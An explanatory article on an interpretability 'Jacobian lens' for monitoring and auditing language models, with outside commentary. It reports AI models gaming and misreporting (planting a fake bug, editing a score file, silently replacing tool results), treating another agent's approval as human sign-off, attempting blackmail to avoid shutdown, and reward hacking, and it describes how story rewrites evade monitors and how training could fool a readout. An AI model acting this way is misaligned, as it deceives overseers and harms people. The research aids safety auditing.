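Some states are hard to monitor with individual words. "Prompt injection" appears in the readout as two separate tokens, but "prompt" also occurs in discussions of user interfaces and "injection" in discussions of medicine. The readout also doesn't show how its words relate. If it contains "user", "assistant" and "deceive", the model may be representing a plan to deceive the user or the user's attempt to deceive it. Gurnee and colleagues add that a harmful behavior practiced often enough in training might become automatic and no longer pass through the representations that their lens reads.

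An attacker can also adapt to a monitor. The chosen Gemini probe missed 2.4% of attacks altered with known jailbreak methods, but 42.5% of those rewritten as stories. The researchers found that a simple rewrite worked about as well as a more complicated procedure that used feedback to refine the attack. They conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. An attacker who can run the same open model, lens and threshold also has the advantage of testing inputs privately.

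If developers reward a model during training for a low deception score from the readout, the model could learn to lower the score without behaving more honestly. Experiments on Claude Haiku 4.5 show that training can also change a readout indirectly. Gurnee and colleagues trained the model to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its tasks. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" then appeared more often in the Jacobian lens during uninterrupted tasks. The model's score for dishonest reporting also fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when the researchers removed the directions for these words. The readout and the behavior changed together under this kind of training, but they might not if developers trained the model directly on the monitor's score.

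### Reading words in audits

In an audit, developers look for dangerous tendencies in a model, often before releasing it. False alarms are less costly there because an auditor can check each one. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to transcripts from Anthropic's audits of its own models, including four from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release:

| What the model did | Words in the readout |
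|---|---|
| Failed to find a software bug and planted a false one | "panic", "fake" |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong result without saying so | "hiding", "secret" |
| Had another agent approve its action and treated this as human approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

In the first case, "fake" appeared before the model had written any word related to deception. But these examples are individual transcripts of known misconduct, so they don't show how often the same words appear in honest work. For example, a coding assistant may legitimately represent "fake" when it creates test data.

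In one audit case, Sonnet 4.5 read emails in a staged scenario and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. As it processed the emails, "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the lens, and so did "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words associated with being tested, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The researchers compared the edited model with the unedited one, so a control that removed unrelated directions would help to rule out general damage. The edited model still declined to blackmail in 93% of runs, which suggests that its good behavior didn't depend only on recognizing the test.

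This is a useful warning to developers about the evaluation itself. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, says that awareness of being evaluated may partly explain the model's good behavior. It also calls the lens "an imperfect tool".

Two other tests used models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One model had learned to exploit flaws in its training rewards. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the readout. These words were common when the researchers made the reply begin with "I", and almost absent in a normal model. But they were already common after the model had trained on documents describing such exploits, before it had practiced any. At that stage, the words may have reflected the subject of the documents more than an intention to deceive.

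Later safety training weakened the signal in this model, but the model still misbehaved in longer coding tasks. The lens showed no signal at any stage on requests unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tested only ordinary conversation would have missed the signal.

In the other model, which had a hidden aim of pleasing the systems that scored its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared even on neutral questions. Neither word appeared in the comparison model, or when the researchers applied the logit lens to the trained model at the same positions. However, the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't would have to notice them among more ordinary entries such as "assistant" and "chat".

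*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, assesses the lens as an auditing tool. He expects it to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses, but he also expects many false positives and doesn't expect it to flag everything important. He says that it may not help in a particular investigation, and that almost no existing interpretability method meets a higher standard than this.

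Nanda reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B and found that a lens fitted on as few as ten short prompts seemed to work well. But on some prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so those prompts gave weaker evidence for a separate step. He also warns that errors in a word's direction probably matter more when researchers edit hidden states than when they only read them. This concern applies to the blackmail experiment, where removing a direction may remove only part of the concept and disturb something else.

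Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory inspired the research, note that the words in a readout are often redundant and may describe aspects of the same thing. "Fake", "fraud" and "trick" at one token may therefore count as only one piece of evidence, so a score that adds up suspicious words could overstate the evidence.

Anthropic applied the lens to audit transcripts in the Opus 4.6 cases, but these cases don't establish that the audit's conclusions, or any 2026 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), relied on the readings. A system card that did rely on them would need to report the word list, how the developer chose it, and how often the same words appear in comparable transcripts without misconduct.
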